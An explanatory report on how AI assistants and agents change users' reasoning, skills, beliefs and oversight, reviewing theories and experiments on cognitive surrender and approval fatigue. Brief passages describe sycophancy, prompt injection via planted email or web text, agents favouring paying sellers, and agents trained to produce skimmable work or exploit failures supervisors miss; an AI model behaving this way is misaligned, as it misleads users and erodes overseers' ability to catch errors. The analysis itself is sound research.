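# How AI assistants and agents change their users' thinking, and how trusted augmentation might be governed

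## What it means for an AI assistant to change its user's thinking

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions, gives advice or does work in response to requests in ordinary language. People use assistants to look things up, write, study and talk through decisions, and increasingly to carry out whole tasks. Psychologists, teachers, employers and lawmakers want to know whether this changes how users reason, how much they learn and what opinions they hold, and whether users lose track of what the assistant is doing on their behalf. The effects vary with how much of the work the assistant takes over.

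Suppose Marta's internet bill goes up by a fifth. She writes a complaint on her phone, and autocomplete suggests a next word after each one she types. This saves her some typing but little else. She noticed the increase herself and decided it was worth a complaint. She still has to work out what to say, and she reads every word as she writes because she must accept or ignore each suggestion.

Now suppose Marta pastes the same bill into a chatbot and asks whether the provider may raise the price mid-contract. It gives her an explanation and a draft letter. The chatbot has found the argument and worded it, but Marta still has to ask the question, judge whether the explanation is right, and decide whether to send the letter. Judging the explanation is hard because she doesn't know the rules, which is why she asked. If she is careful, she will look up her contract, but if she is in a hurry, she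 may send the letter as it is.

Finally, suppose Marta has an AI agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a task with many steps with little human direction. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "agentic tool" in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, because the people who design and use such a system still set its goals and limits. Marta connected the agent to her email some months ago. It flags the higher bill, compares other tariffs, fills in the form for a cheaper provider and sends her a message asking for approval. OpenAI advertises a similar use in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which lists catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal among the everyday jobs of the company's new agents. Marta now sets goals and permissions beforehand, and afterwards she approves the result, refuses it or asks for changes.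 She no longer does the work in between, which would have taught her how tariffs compare and what her contract allows, and she did not even have to notice the problem.

### Augmentation and automation

Zhou, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence Augmentation*, define augmentation as the use of information technology to enhance people's ability, intelligence and performance. In automation, the machine carries out the task without the person. The idea of augmentation goes back to two American computing pioneers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work. He contrasted this with half-automated systems, whose operators do only what engineers could not automate. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) described the aim as increasing a person's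 capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He counted the person's training as part of the system, alongside tools, language and methods.

Marta's chatbot has already crossed Licklider's line, since it supplies the argument as well as the typing. But she might use the same chatbot differently, writing her own case first and then asking it to find weaknesses. Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognition whom Pillay (2026) interviewed in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, distinguishes delegating to an AI system from cooperating with it. Which of the two is happening depends as much on how the person uses the software as on the software itself.

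Trusted augmentation is AI that extends a person's thinking and that the person has good reason to rely on, because it is accurate enough, serves their interests and lets them check its work. A system can meet some of these conditions but not others. An accurate agent that steers Marta towards whichever provider pays its maker a commission does not serve her interests. An agent that is accurate and serves her interests, but shows her only a signed contract, does not let her check its work. Her confidence in an agent is not enough either, because people can trust a system without good reason.

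### Four kinds of change

Four things about Marta might change, and a researcher who has measured one of them has learned rather little about the others.

Marta's reasoning may change while the AI is at hand. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when someone hands a mental task to an outside aid, such as a list, a calculator or a chatbot. People did this long before computers, often sensibly. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave coined a narrower term, cognitive surrender, for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own judgment. Automation bias, an older idea, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Zhou and colleagues mention a driver whose navigation device gives directions into a lake. A driver who keeps going shows automation bias, because the water is in plain view. Cognitive surrender can happen without such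 a warning sign, and the adopted answer may well be correct. To discourage both, designers sometimes add friction, a step that makes users think before accepting an AI's output. For instance, a chatbot might ask Marta for her own view of the contract before showing its explanation.

Unaided performance is how well a person does a task after the AI has gone away, and it can move in the opposite direction from performance with the AI's help. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on generative AI and human capability, bases its whole account on this point. It assesses the joint output of person and machine separately from the knowledge and judgment that the person retains, so that a gain in the joint output cannot hide a loss in the person. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, and an experienced lawyer who stops drafting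 contracts may suffer it. A trainee who has never drafted a contract alone has no such skill to lose. For that case, the review reports the term never-skilling, which means failing to acquire basic competence during training. The lawyer may need only occasional practice, whereas the trainee needs to be taught.

An assistant may also change what its user believes or wants. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. If Marta writes that the provider has cheated her, a sycophantic reply agrees, and she becomes more confident than the contract justifies. Researchers who study real conversations use a broader concept, disempowerment potential, which is the risk that a conversation leaves a user with distorted beliefs, values not their own, or actions against their values. Changing a user's opinion is not harmful in itself. If the chatbot points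 Marta to a clause she overlooked, she should change her mind. Researchers therefore need to know whether a new view is better founded than the old one and whether the person would stand by it on reflection, as well as how many people change their views after talking to an AI. The first two are much harder to measure.

Oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting or stopping it when needed. Marta does this without separate effort when she uses autocomplete, because she reads each word anyway. When she uses an agent, oversight is nearly all she has left to do, and other people may be working against her. In a prompt injection, for example, someone plants text where an AI will read it, so that the AI follows their instructions instead of the user's. The text might be in an email or on a shop's web page, and Marta may never see it.

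The four changes affect one another, and supervision depends most on the others. Zhou and colleagues quote the design theorist Donald Norman, who observed that automation works best in normal conditions and tends to fail in difficult ones, when people need it most. The supervisor then has to step in at the hardest moment, possibly with little recent practice. In Pillay's article, Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, makes the related complaint that companies assume experts will be there to catch the machine's errors, while their products let learners skip the effort that builds expertise. It would take evidence beyond her argument to show whether this has happened on any scale.

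### Passing and lasting effects

A person who does worse when the assistant is taken away may have lost a skill, or she may be annoyed, out of the habit, or still adjusting to working alone. Riva and colleagues note that when an experiment removes the AI and tests people immediately, a drop in motivation can look just like a drop in ability. Sam Gilbert, a professor at University College London who studies cognition, told Pillay that the incentive to use a mental faculty differs from the capacity to use it. Maps took away most of the reason to memorise routes, but people can still memorise one when they need to. Gilbert thinks technology distorts incentives but doubts that it changes basic human abilities.

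His analogy may not hold for every skill. Most adults can relearn how to memorise a route in an afternoon, but reading a scan or drafting a contract takes years to learn, and someone who never built the skill has nothing to fall back on. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to test the same people again after a delay, ideally once they have had a chance to practise. If performance recovers quickly, the effect was temporary. Researchers need to retest opinions too, because a shift they measure minutes after a conversation may have faded a month later.

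Most of the evidence that Riva and colleagues gathered covers individual performance over minutes to weeks, and Pillay also notes the lack of data that follow people over long periods. Without such data, nobody can show whether short-term losses build up over years of use or wear off.

### Personal agents in late 2026

Until recently, an agent like the one in Marta's story would have been only a demonstration. In September 2026, two large technology companies released such agents to consumers. Meta's agent, Muse, came out on 8 September and can browse the web, send emails and book travel. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with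 an average purchase of over $200, and in the first week Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits.

OpenAI announced Dots, its personal AI agents, on 29 September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, telling the audience that they could delegate to a dot as they would to a capable engineer or a chief of staff, which is delegation in Clark's sense. Depending on which accounts the user connects, a dot can browse, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes a sceptical reporter who set up a dot, typed in nothing further, and began to receive notifications about things it had flagged for her. At first only subscribers paying $100 a month could use Dots, but on 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan and to Britain,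 Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

These agents operate within limits. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give their dots goals and define what the dots may do on their own, and it lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. American subscribers can complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval, Ortiz reports, and a new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect work in the background. Having these controls doesn't mean people often use them, and an approval button that someone presses without reading adds a step but hardly any friction in the sense above.

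Agents are gaining wider access. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and OpenAI plans to give each one its own email address so that users can forward messages to it. Forwarded messages expose the agent to text written by strangers, which could include prompt injections. Meta's plans raise a question about loyalty, because the company intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Osmonbekov points out that shopping through an agent also gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover. The fee gives buyers a reason to ask whether Muse favours the sellers who pay, though it does not prove that it does.

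### What different studies can establish

Claims about all four changes rest on several kinds of research, and it helps to know in advance how much weight each can bear.

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use the AI or go without it. This makes the two groups alike on average in talent, age, motivation and everything else, so if their scores then differ by more than chance would explain, the AI caused the difference. The estimated effect is the average score of the group with AI minus the average score of the group without it. That estimate can depend heavily on when researchers measure the scores. In a field experiment that Riva and colleagues review, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised with or without an AI tutor and later sat an exam without it. The students who had the tutor did better in practice but worse on the exam, so the practice grades alone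 would have been misleading about learning. Many experiments also use short, artificial tasks, and a result from an hour in a laboratory may not hold for someone who has used an assistant every day for two years.

A before-and-after comparison follows the same people or workplace from before the AI arrives to after. Riva and colleagues cite a study that compared how often doctors found growths in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the doctors began using AI routinely. Such studies observe professionals at work, but other things change over the same months, such as the mix of patients or the workload, so the researchers cannot be sure that the AI made the difference. It helps to compare users with people who have not yet received the tool. Another study in the review did this with 5,172 customer-support workers, whose company introduced an assistant in stages. The results of those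 still waiting for it show what would probably have happened without it.

Surveys are the most direct way to learn what people think about their own use of AI, including what worries them. They can also show correlations. In a survey of 666 people, again from the review by Riva and colleagues, frequent users of AI scored lower on critical thinking. AI use could weaken critical thinking, people who dislike effortful thought could turn to AI more often, or a third factor such as age could affect both. A survey taken at a single moment cannot separate these explanations. Surveys are also limited when they ask about people's own mental habits, because someone who has stopped checking an assistant's answers may not be aware of it.

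A usage record is a log of what people asked an AI system and what the system did. It covers behaviour in ordinary life, often for millions of people, and does not rely on anyone's memory. The early figures for Muse depend heavily on what the company counts. The 10 million people Zuckerberg cited had set up an agent. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data from some weeks after the launch, which showed that more than 4 million people used Muse in any way in a given week and more than 3 million typed at least one request. The others used an agent that week without asking it for anything. The log cannot show whether they read what the agent did for them, what they would have done without it, or whether they could still have done the job themselves.

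## Theories of why people think less as AI does more

A usage log may show that people have stopped reading what their agents do for them, but not why. Several theories try to explain it, and they differ on whether anything has gone wrong. The oldest dates from the early 1980s and is about work in control rooms.

### Skills that fade between emergencies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discusses industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over routine control. The designers of these systems tended to regard human operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could. The operators still had to do the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it failed.

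Automation makes it harder for people to take over manually. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand loses the fine timing needed to do it smoothly. He also recalls less of what he knows about the plant, because people retrieve knowledge best when they use it often. And when he takes over, he has no picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators would come in up to half an hour before their shift to build that picture, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

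Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their eyes on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", since they have no way to verify those decisions as they happen.

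Her account predicts that people handle failures worse as failures become rarer, so the most successful systems may need the most operator training. It also predicts that this decline will be delayed, because the first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand and still had skills that their successors would never acquire.

Some of the research Bainbridge reviewed was more encouraging. In one study, pilots said that with the autopilot on they planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields to show that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Plant operators and pilots are trained professionals, whereas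 Marta was never an expert on internet tariffs and so has less skill to lose. But she too would have to step in without knowing what her agent has been doing.

### AI as a third system of thought

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add System 3, which is automated reasoning done outside the brain by AI systems. Their Tri-System Theory describes the routes a person can take through the three systems to an answer.

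Suppose Marta asks her chatbot whether the provider may raise its price. In cognitive offloading, she works out what she needs to know, has the chatbot find the relevant clause, and judges for herself what it means. In cognitive surrender, she has at most a brief first reaction before she adopts the chatbot's conclusion as her own. Shaw and Nave also describe an "autopilot" route, on which she adopts the answer without any first reaction. But the chatbot (System 3) can also prompt deliberation. If its reply contradicts what Marta remembers of her contract, she may go and read it.

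A fully competent person can surrender in her first conversation with a chatbot, whereas Bainbridge's operators lose their skills over months or years. Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be most common when people are short of time, know little about the subject, trust AI or want to avoid effort. They predict that people who surrender will rarely override the AI, will give shorter justifications and will feel confident even when wrong. They also predict that these people's accuracy will rise and fall with the AI's, as it did in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

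The distinction between offloading and surrender might also explain why earlier tools did less harm to learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students retained less mathematical knowledge when they used generative AI. It contrasts generative AI with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which took over narrow tasks and left the reasoning to the student. The lower retention fits this explanation but does not by itself show that students surrendered, because they may have spent less time on the problems.

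In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) defend a rival theory and doubt that surrender is anything new. Patients accept a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and philosophers have long studied this kind of deference. Ganapini and colleagues expect a confident human adviser who gave the same answers as the chatbot to produce much the same behaviour. But they also cite an experiment by Glickman and Sharot in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI adds nothing new to deference.

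### Aids that count as part of the mind

Bainbridge, like Shaw and Nave, treats whatever the machine takes over as thinking that the person no longer does. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that thinking can also happen outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players judge whether a falling shape fits a gap. Rotating the shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant rotated the shape, we would count that as part of the player's thinking, so we should also count it when the button does the same job.

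Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, then does the same. Otto uses his notebook the way Inga uses her memory, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Four features make his case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it might be relevant, he can easily find the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

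If an AI assistant can be part of someone's mind in this way, a poor score on an unaided test may reflect the loss of part of that mind. Clark and Chalmers expect competence to drop when the aid is removed, as it would if the person lost part of her brain. Taking away Otto's notebook would show how much he depends on it, not that he was wrong to keep one.

Marta's chatbot is only partly like Otto's notebook, because it gives her conclusions she has never considered, whereas Otto wrote down things he had already accepted. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail their conditions too, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That description now fits many more people. Otto's automatic trust in his notebook helps make it part of his mind, but from the outside such trust looks much like surrender. An aid can also be part of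 the mind and still be wrong. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote down 51st Street. On their view he believes what he wrote, and he walks to the wrong place. Trusted augmentation also requires that the person have good reason to rely on the aid and be able to check it.

### Influence before deliberation

The System 0 account borrows the idea of an extended mind but draws a more worrying conclusion. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, describe AI as a layer beneath intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2) that processes information before either of them does. When a search engine puts an AI summary above its results, for example, the AI has already chosen what deserves attention. Marta's agent does the same when it decides which bills to flag. However carefully she thinks about the internet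 bill, she may never consider the insurance premium, because the agent left it out. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *System 0*, add that an AI that extends a person's abilities may also narrow her thinking through sycophancy and amplified bias.

Ganapini and colleagues, some of whom devised System 0, now go further and warn of "cognitive colonization". Otto's notebook serves only his purposes, but an AI assistant is built to pursue aims its company chose, such as keeping users engaged. Colonization happens when a person habitually relies on such a system, mistakes its output for her own judgment, cannot see the aims behind it, and would reject the results if she reflected on them. Telling people to be more vigilant would not be enough, since they would not notice the influence they were meant to resist.

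Ganapini and colleagues' main evidence that such influence lasts is an experiment by Vicente and Matute. Participants did a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from a biased AI and kept reproducing its bias after the AI was gone. Ganapini and colleagues argue that Tri-System Theory cannot easily explain this, because surrender ends when the consultation does. But Shaw and Nave allow that repeated exposure to AI answers can retrain a person's intuition. Lasting influence also doesn't show that the AI has become part of the person's mind, since a student who learns from a faulty textbook also keeps making its errors, and we don't consider the textbook part of her mind.

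*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) builds on System 0 but notes that nobody has yet validated it directly. The cognitive scientist Jara-Ettinger asks in *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?* (Communications of the ACM) whether people who do not use ChatGPT are really so different from those who do. He adds that people have feared for critical thinking with each new technology and that the worst "hasn't quite happened". His question is more relevant to the claim that AI changes the structure of the mind than to the simpler claim that AI affects which options people consider.

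### How supervising agents could weaken supervision

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents. It starts from the point that somebody has to watch an agent while it works, because agents can delete files or make payments that are hard to reverse, developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions beforehand, and the finished output does not always show what went wrong.

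The user has to oversee the agent while trying to get her own work done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than she can read them, and it keeps interrupting her for permission. After enough requests, she stops paying close attention to what she approves, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. She also starts taking shortcuts. In a study they cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

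Meanwhile the agent does the work that used to keep the user in practice, and she loses track of where the task stands. This makes her worse at spotting the next error and more dependent on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

AI agents add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, because developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and often judge agents by how users respond. An alert supervisor refuses a weak plan, but a tired one may approve it because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts both supervisors' approvals as signs of success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent then gets less scrutiny and more undeserved approvals, which feed into the next round of training. This happens whenever approval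 stops being a good measure of correct work, even if nobody intends it. An agent might also learn which kinds of failure its supervisors tend to miss.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. Studies and first-hand reports from people who work with coding agents support the steps about fatigue and shortcuts, but much of the evidence on lost skill comes from chatbots and other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues present the complete loop only as a possibility. Their slogan also blurs the difference between supervising work and no longer doing it. People lose skills mainly because they no longer do the work, and supervising it closely might preserve some of those skills. Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular unaided practice for employees, which would make little sense if supervision itself did all the damage.

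Some object that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that she must follow as they happen. To the objection that better training will make human oversight unnecessary, they reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of tired supervisors would reward the wrong things. They add that human feedback can't be counted on to correct errors, because training increasingly uses feedback from AI models. But this trend also weakens the feedback loop they describe, since tired supervisors' approvals do less harm when they have less influence on training.

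### When checking less makes sense

Someone who no longer checks her calculator's sums has learned that calculators are reliable. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education (2026) makes the same point about well-defined tasks in which AI is more accurate than people. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) explains that the usual goal in automation research is for people's reliance on a system to match its actual reliability. By that standard, people should check AI less as it becomes more reliable.

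An invented example makes the reasoning exact. Suppose Marta checks her agent's work only when a check saves her more than it costs. Let p be the chance that the agent has made an error, d the share of errors she would catch, L the loss from an error she misses, and c the cost of checking. She should check when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs her €2 worth of time.

| Invented situation | p | d | L (€) | p × d × L (€) | Worth checking? |
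|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent, small tasks | 0.10 | 0.60 | 50 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Better agent, small tasks | 0.02 | 0.60 | 50 | 0.6 | No |
| Better agent, large tasks | 0.02 | 0.60 | 500 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Better agent, large tasks, faded skill | 0.02 | 0.15 | 500 | 1.5 | No |

When the agent improves, Marta is right to stop checking small tasks. Once it starts signing contracts for her, a mistake costs ten times as much, and she should start checking again. But if she has lost skill in the meantime and would catch only 15% of errors, checking won't be worth her time.

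Marta still ends up worse off. Without checks, errors cost her an average of €10 per task (0.02 × €500). With her old skill, she would have spent €2 on the check and lost €4 to the errors she missed, a total of €6. The faded skill therefore costs her €4 per task, although each decision not to check made sense when she made it. So the rational view and Bainbridge's can both be right. Marta's skill fades while she has good reason not to use it, and a formula applied to one task at a time leaves out the value of staying in practice.

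The formula also assumes that Marta knows p. In the simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it, and only verifying gives them accurate information about the AI. Otherwise they get a vaguer and overly optimistic impression. If an update made Marta's agent worse, she might not find out for months. Occasional checks are therefore useful for more than catching errors. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models tasks with many steps, concludes that as agents make fewer errors, checks matter less for catching them and more for keeping users' trust at the right level.

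Overestimating an AI's reliability also leads to a larger loss than underestimating it by the same factor. In the model from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a worker whose AI errs m times as often as they believe chooses the wrong amount of checking and loses m − 1 − ln m, where ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who thinks the AI errs half as often as it does (m = 2) loses about 0.31 in the model's units, while someone who thinks it errs twice as often as it does (m = ½) loses about 0.19.

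### Observations that would separate the theories

Every theory can explain why someone presses "approve" without reading, so counting approvals won't show which theory is right. Researchers could vary the AI's error rate and the seriousness of its mistakes, and tell participants about both. If people are being rational, they should check more when mistakes are more likely or more serious. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that each halving of the error rate will cut checking time by the same number of minutes. It also predicts that as long as some checking is worthwhile, a better AI will not reduce the number of errors that people miss, because well-informed people will cut back their checking just enough to offset the improvement. Tri-System Theory predicts that many people will keep accepting answers without checking them, even when they know that the stakes have risen.

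If more errors slip through as the AI improves, people may trust it too much or may have lost the ability to catch its errors. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting errors in an agent's work and requiring everyone to look for them, which would measure d directly. Bainbridge would expect d to fall over months of use, especially among people who no longer do the task themselves, as would Mitchell and colleagues. If the AI's greater reliability is the only reason people check less, d need not fall.

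To test whether surrender is just ordinary deference, researchers could give some participants the chatbot's answers and others the same answers from a confident human adviser. If both groups accept the wrong answers equally often, there is little need to posit a third system. Testing System 0 requires changing what people see before they ask for anything. Researchers might randomly assign them different AI selections from the same material and record which options they then consider. A bias that persists after people stop using the AI would be strong evidence for System 0 only if it lasted longer than the bias from an equally faulty textbook.

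The extended mind thesis is partly a proposal about what the word "belief" should cover, so no experiment can settle it. But experiments can test the hopeful conclusion that a reliable aid leaves a person no worse off. If that conclusion is right, people who lose their assistant and then get it back should perform as well as ever. If they overlook errors they would once have caught, they have lost something that the assistant did not replace.

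The feedback loop is the hardest part to observe from outside because it runs through developers' training data. A developer could train two copies of a model, one on approvals from rested reviewers and one on approvals from tired reviewers, and ask fresh experts to compare their work. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the copy trained on tired reviewers' approvals should produce work that is easier to skim and has errors that are harder to find.

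## Experiments on reasoning with an AI assistant at hand

In most experiments on how people reason with an AI assistant, researchers set questions with known answers, let some participants consult a chatbot, and arrange for the chatbot to be wrong some of the time. If people check its answers, its mistakes should have little effect on their accuracy.

Shaw and Nave ran three such experiments to test their Tri-System Theory, with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a problem. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions and planned analyses beforehand.

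### A chatbot with planted errors

The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Many people have seen the original, so Shaw and Nave used seven problems of this type with new wording.

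In the first experiment, 121 people solved the problems alone in a laboratory. Another 238 had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, beside each problem and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. It behaved normally on anything other than the current problem. Participants did not know about the planted errors.

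Participants with access to a chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. These figures include problems on which they never opened it. Correct chatbot answers therefore raised accuracy by 25 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 14, which Shaw and Nave round up to 15 in their summary.

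The most quoted result is that people followed about 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers. That figure covers only the problems on which participants opened the chatbot, which they did for 52.8% of the problems with a planted error. They therefore consulted it and gave its wrong answer on about 42% of all the problems with a planted error.

Even 42% overstates the chatbot's influence. The planted error was the tempting answer that people often reach by themselves, and those without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" before reading it in the chatbot's answer counts as having followed the chatbot. The drop in accuracy, about 14 extra wrong answers per 100 problems, is a better measure of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups.

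### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. On the one problem that everyone attempted without a chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under the time limit got 71.3% of problems correct when the chatbot was right, far more than people managed alone with unlimited time. When it was wrong, they got 12.1% correct, compared with 20.4% for those without the limit. Participants under the time limit were not reliably worse than others at telling good advice from bad, but in a combined analysis of all three experiments they were less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one.

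In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong chatbot answers they saw, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were not simply more suspicious of it.

| Percentage correct | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All chatbot problems |
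|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | about 51 |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 49.6 |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 63.3 |

Pay and feedback helped people at least as much when they worked alone. When the chatbot was wrong, people scored 19 points lower than they did alone if they had pay and feedback, and 12 points lower if they didn't. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one problem alone. Shaw and Nave also introduced pay and feedback together, so their effects can't be separated in this experiment.

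Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a good AI system should help its users when it is right and not harm them when it is wrong. None of the conditions in the table meets that standard.

### Who follows wrong answers

People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes. In the first experiment, a participant whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after opening the chatbot. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after solving the problems, so relying on the chatbot may have led some of them to report more trust.

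People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, did better than others when the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, this was at least partly because they consulted it less. Those who did open it were not reliably better at rejecting its errors in that experiment, but they were when Shaw and Nave combined all three experiments. Scores on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted resistance to the errors more strongly than need for cognition did.

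### Saying "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Such details rarely appear in text online, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered the questions incorrectly. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

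In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with recorded AI answers, which ruled out technical failures, the rates were 44% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, half the participants played for money. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining cost nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people admit ignorance more often, but that it would do so less if they had AI. None of the three experiments supported the second prediction. When reminders of the payment appeared with every question, money raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, and AI reduced declining just as much. Without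 money, people declined 35% of questions when they saw no AI answer and 1% when they saw one.

Access to AI also led people to give fewer correct answers. Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI's wrong answers must therefore have replaced some correct ones that participants had or could have worked out, as well as filling in questions they would have skipped. Participants who stood to win or lose money asked for advice slightly less often and got more answers right, though still fewer than people without AI.

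### Confidence

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, and people without it at 65. Part of that difference was justified, since the chatbot group was about five points more accurate overall, even counting the wrong advice. But people overestimated how well they had done by 26 points with the chatbot, compared with about 20 without it. Participants who received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every problem, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, though the answers they felt surer about were still more often correct.

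The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger on the film questions. Without AI or payment, participants reported a confidence of about 30 and got 28% right, so on average their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, they reported 76 and got 10% right. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a similar problem in people who used ChatGPT for logical reasoning, and adds that stopping after one prompt limits the help they get more than they realise.

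### Surrender or reasonable trust

Much of this behaviour, though it can look careless, is what one would expect from sensible people who trust a source that is usually right. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments had no reason to suspect that the chatbot would be wrong half the time. Someone who solves fewer than half of such puzzles alone, and believes that a chatbot solves nine in ten, should take its answer. The first two experiments also had no penalty for mistakes, so by the rule in the previous section, checking was not worth any effort.

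Shaw and Nave's own averages support this defence. In the first experiment, people solved slightly more problems with a chatbot that gave wrong answers half the time than they did alone. The same was true in the second experiment, with or without the time limit. The benefit disappeared only in the group that received pay and feedback, whose members could solve 64% of the problems alone.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was almost always wrong. But whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what a person knows at the time, and the participants did not know how bad this advice was. Under the experiments' payment rule, an answer with probability p of being right earns 10 × (2p − 1) cents on average, which is more than zero whenever p is above one half. Anyone who thought the AI was more likely right than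 wrong should therefore have answered. The experiments show convincingly that misplaced trust loses people money, but not that the trust was unreasonable. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, no one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

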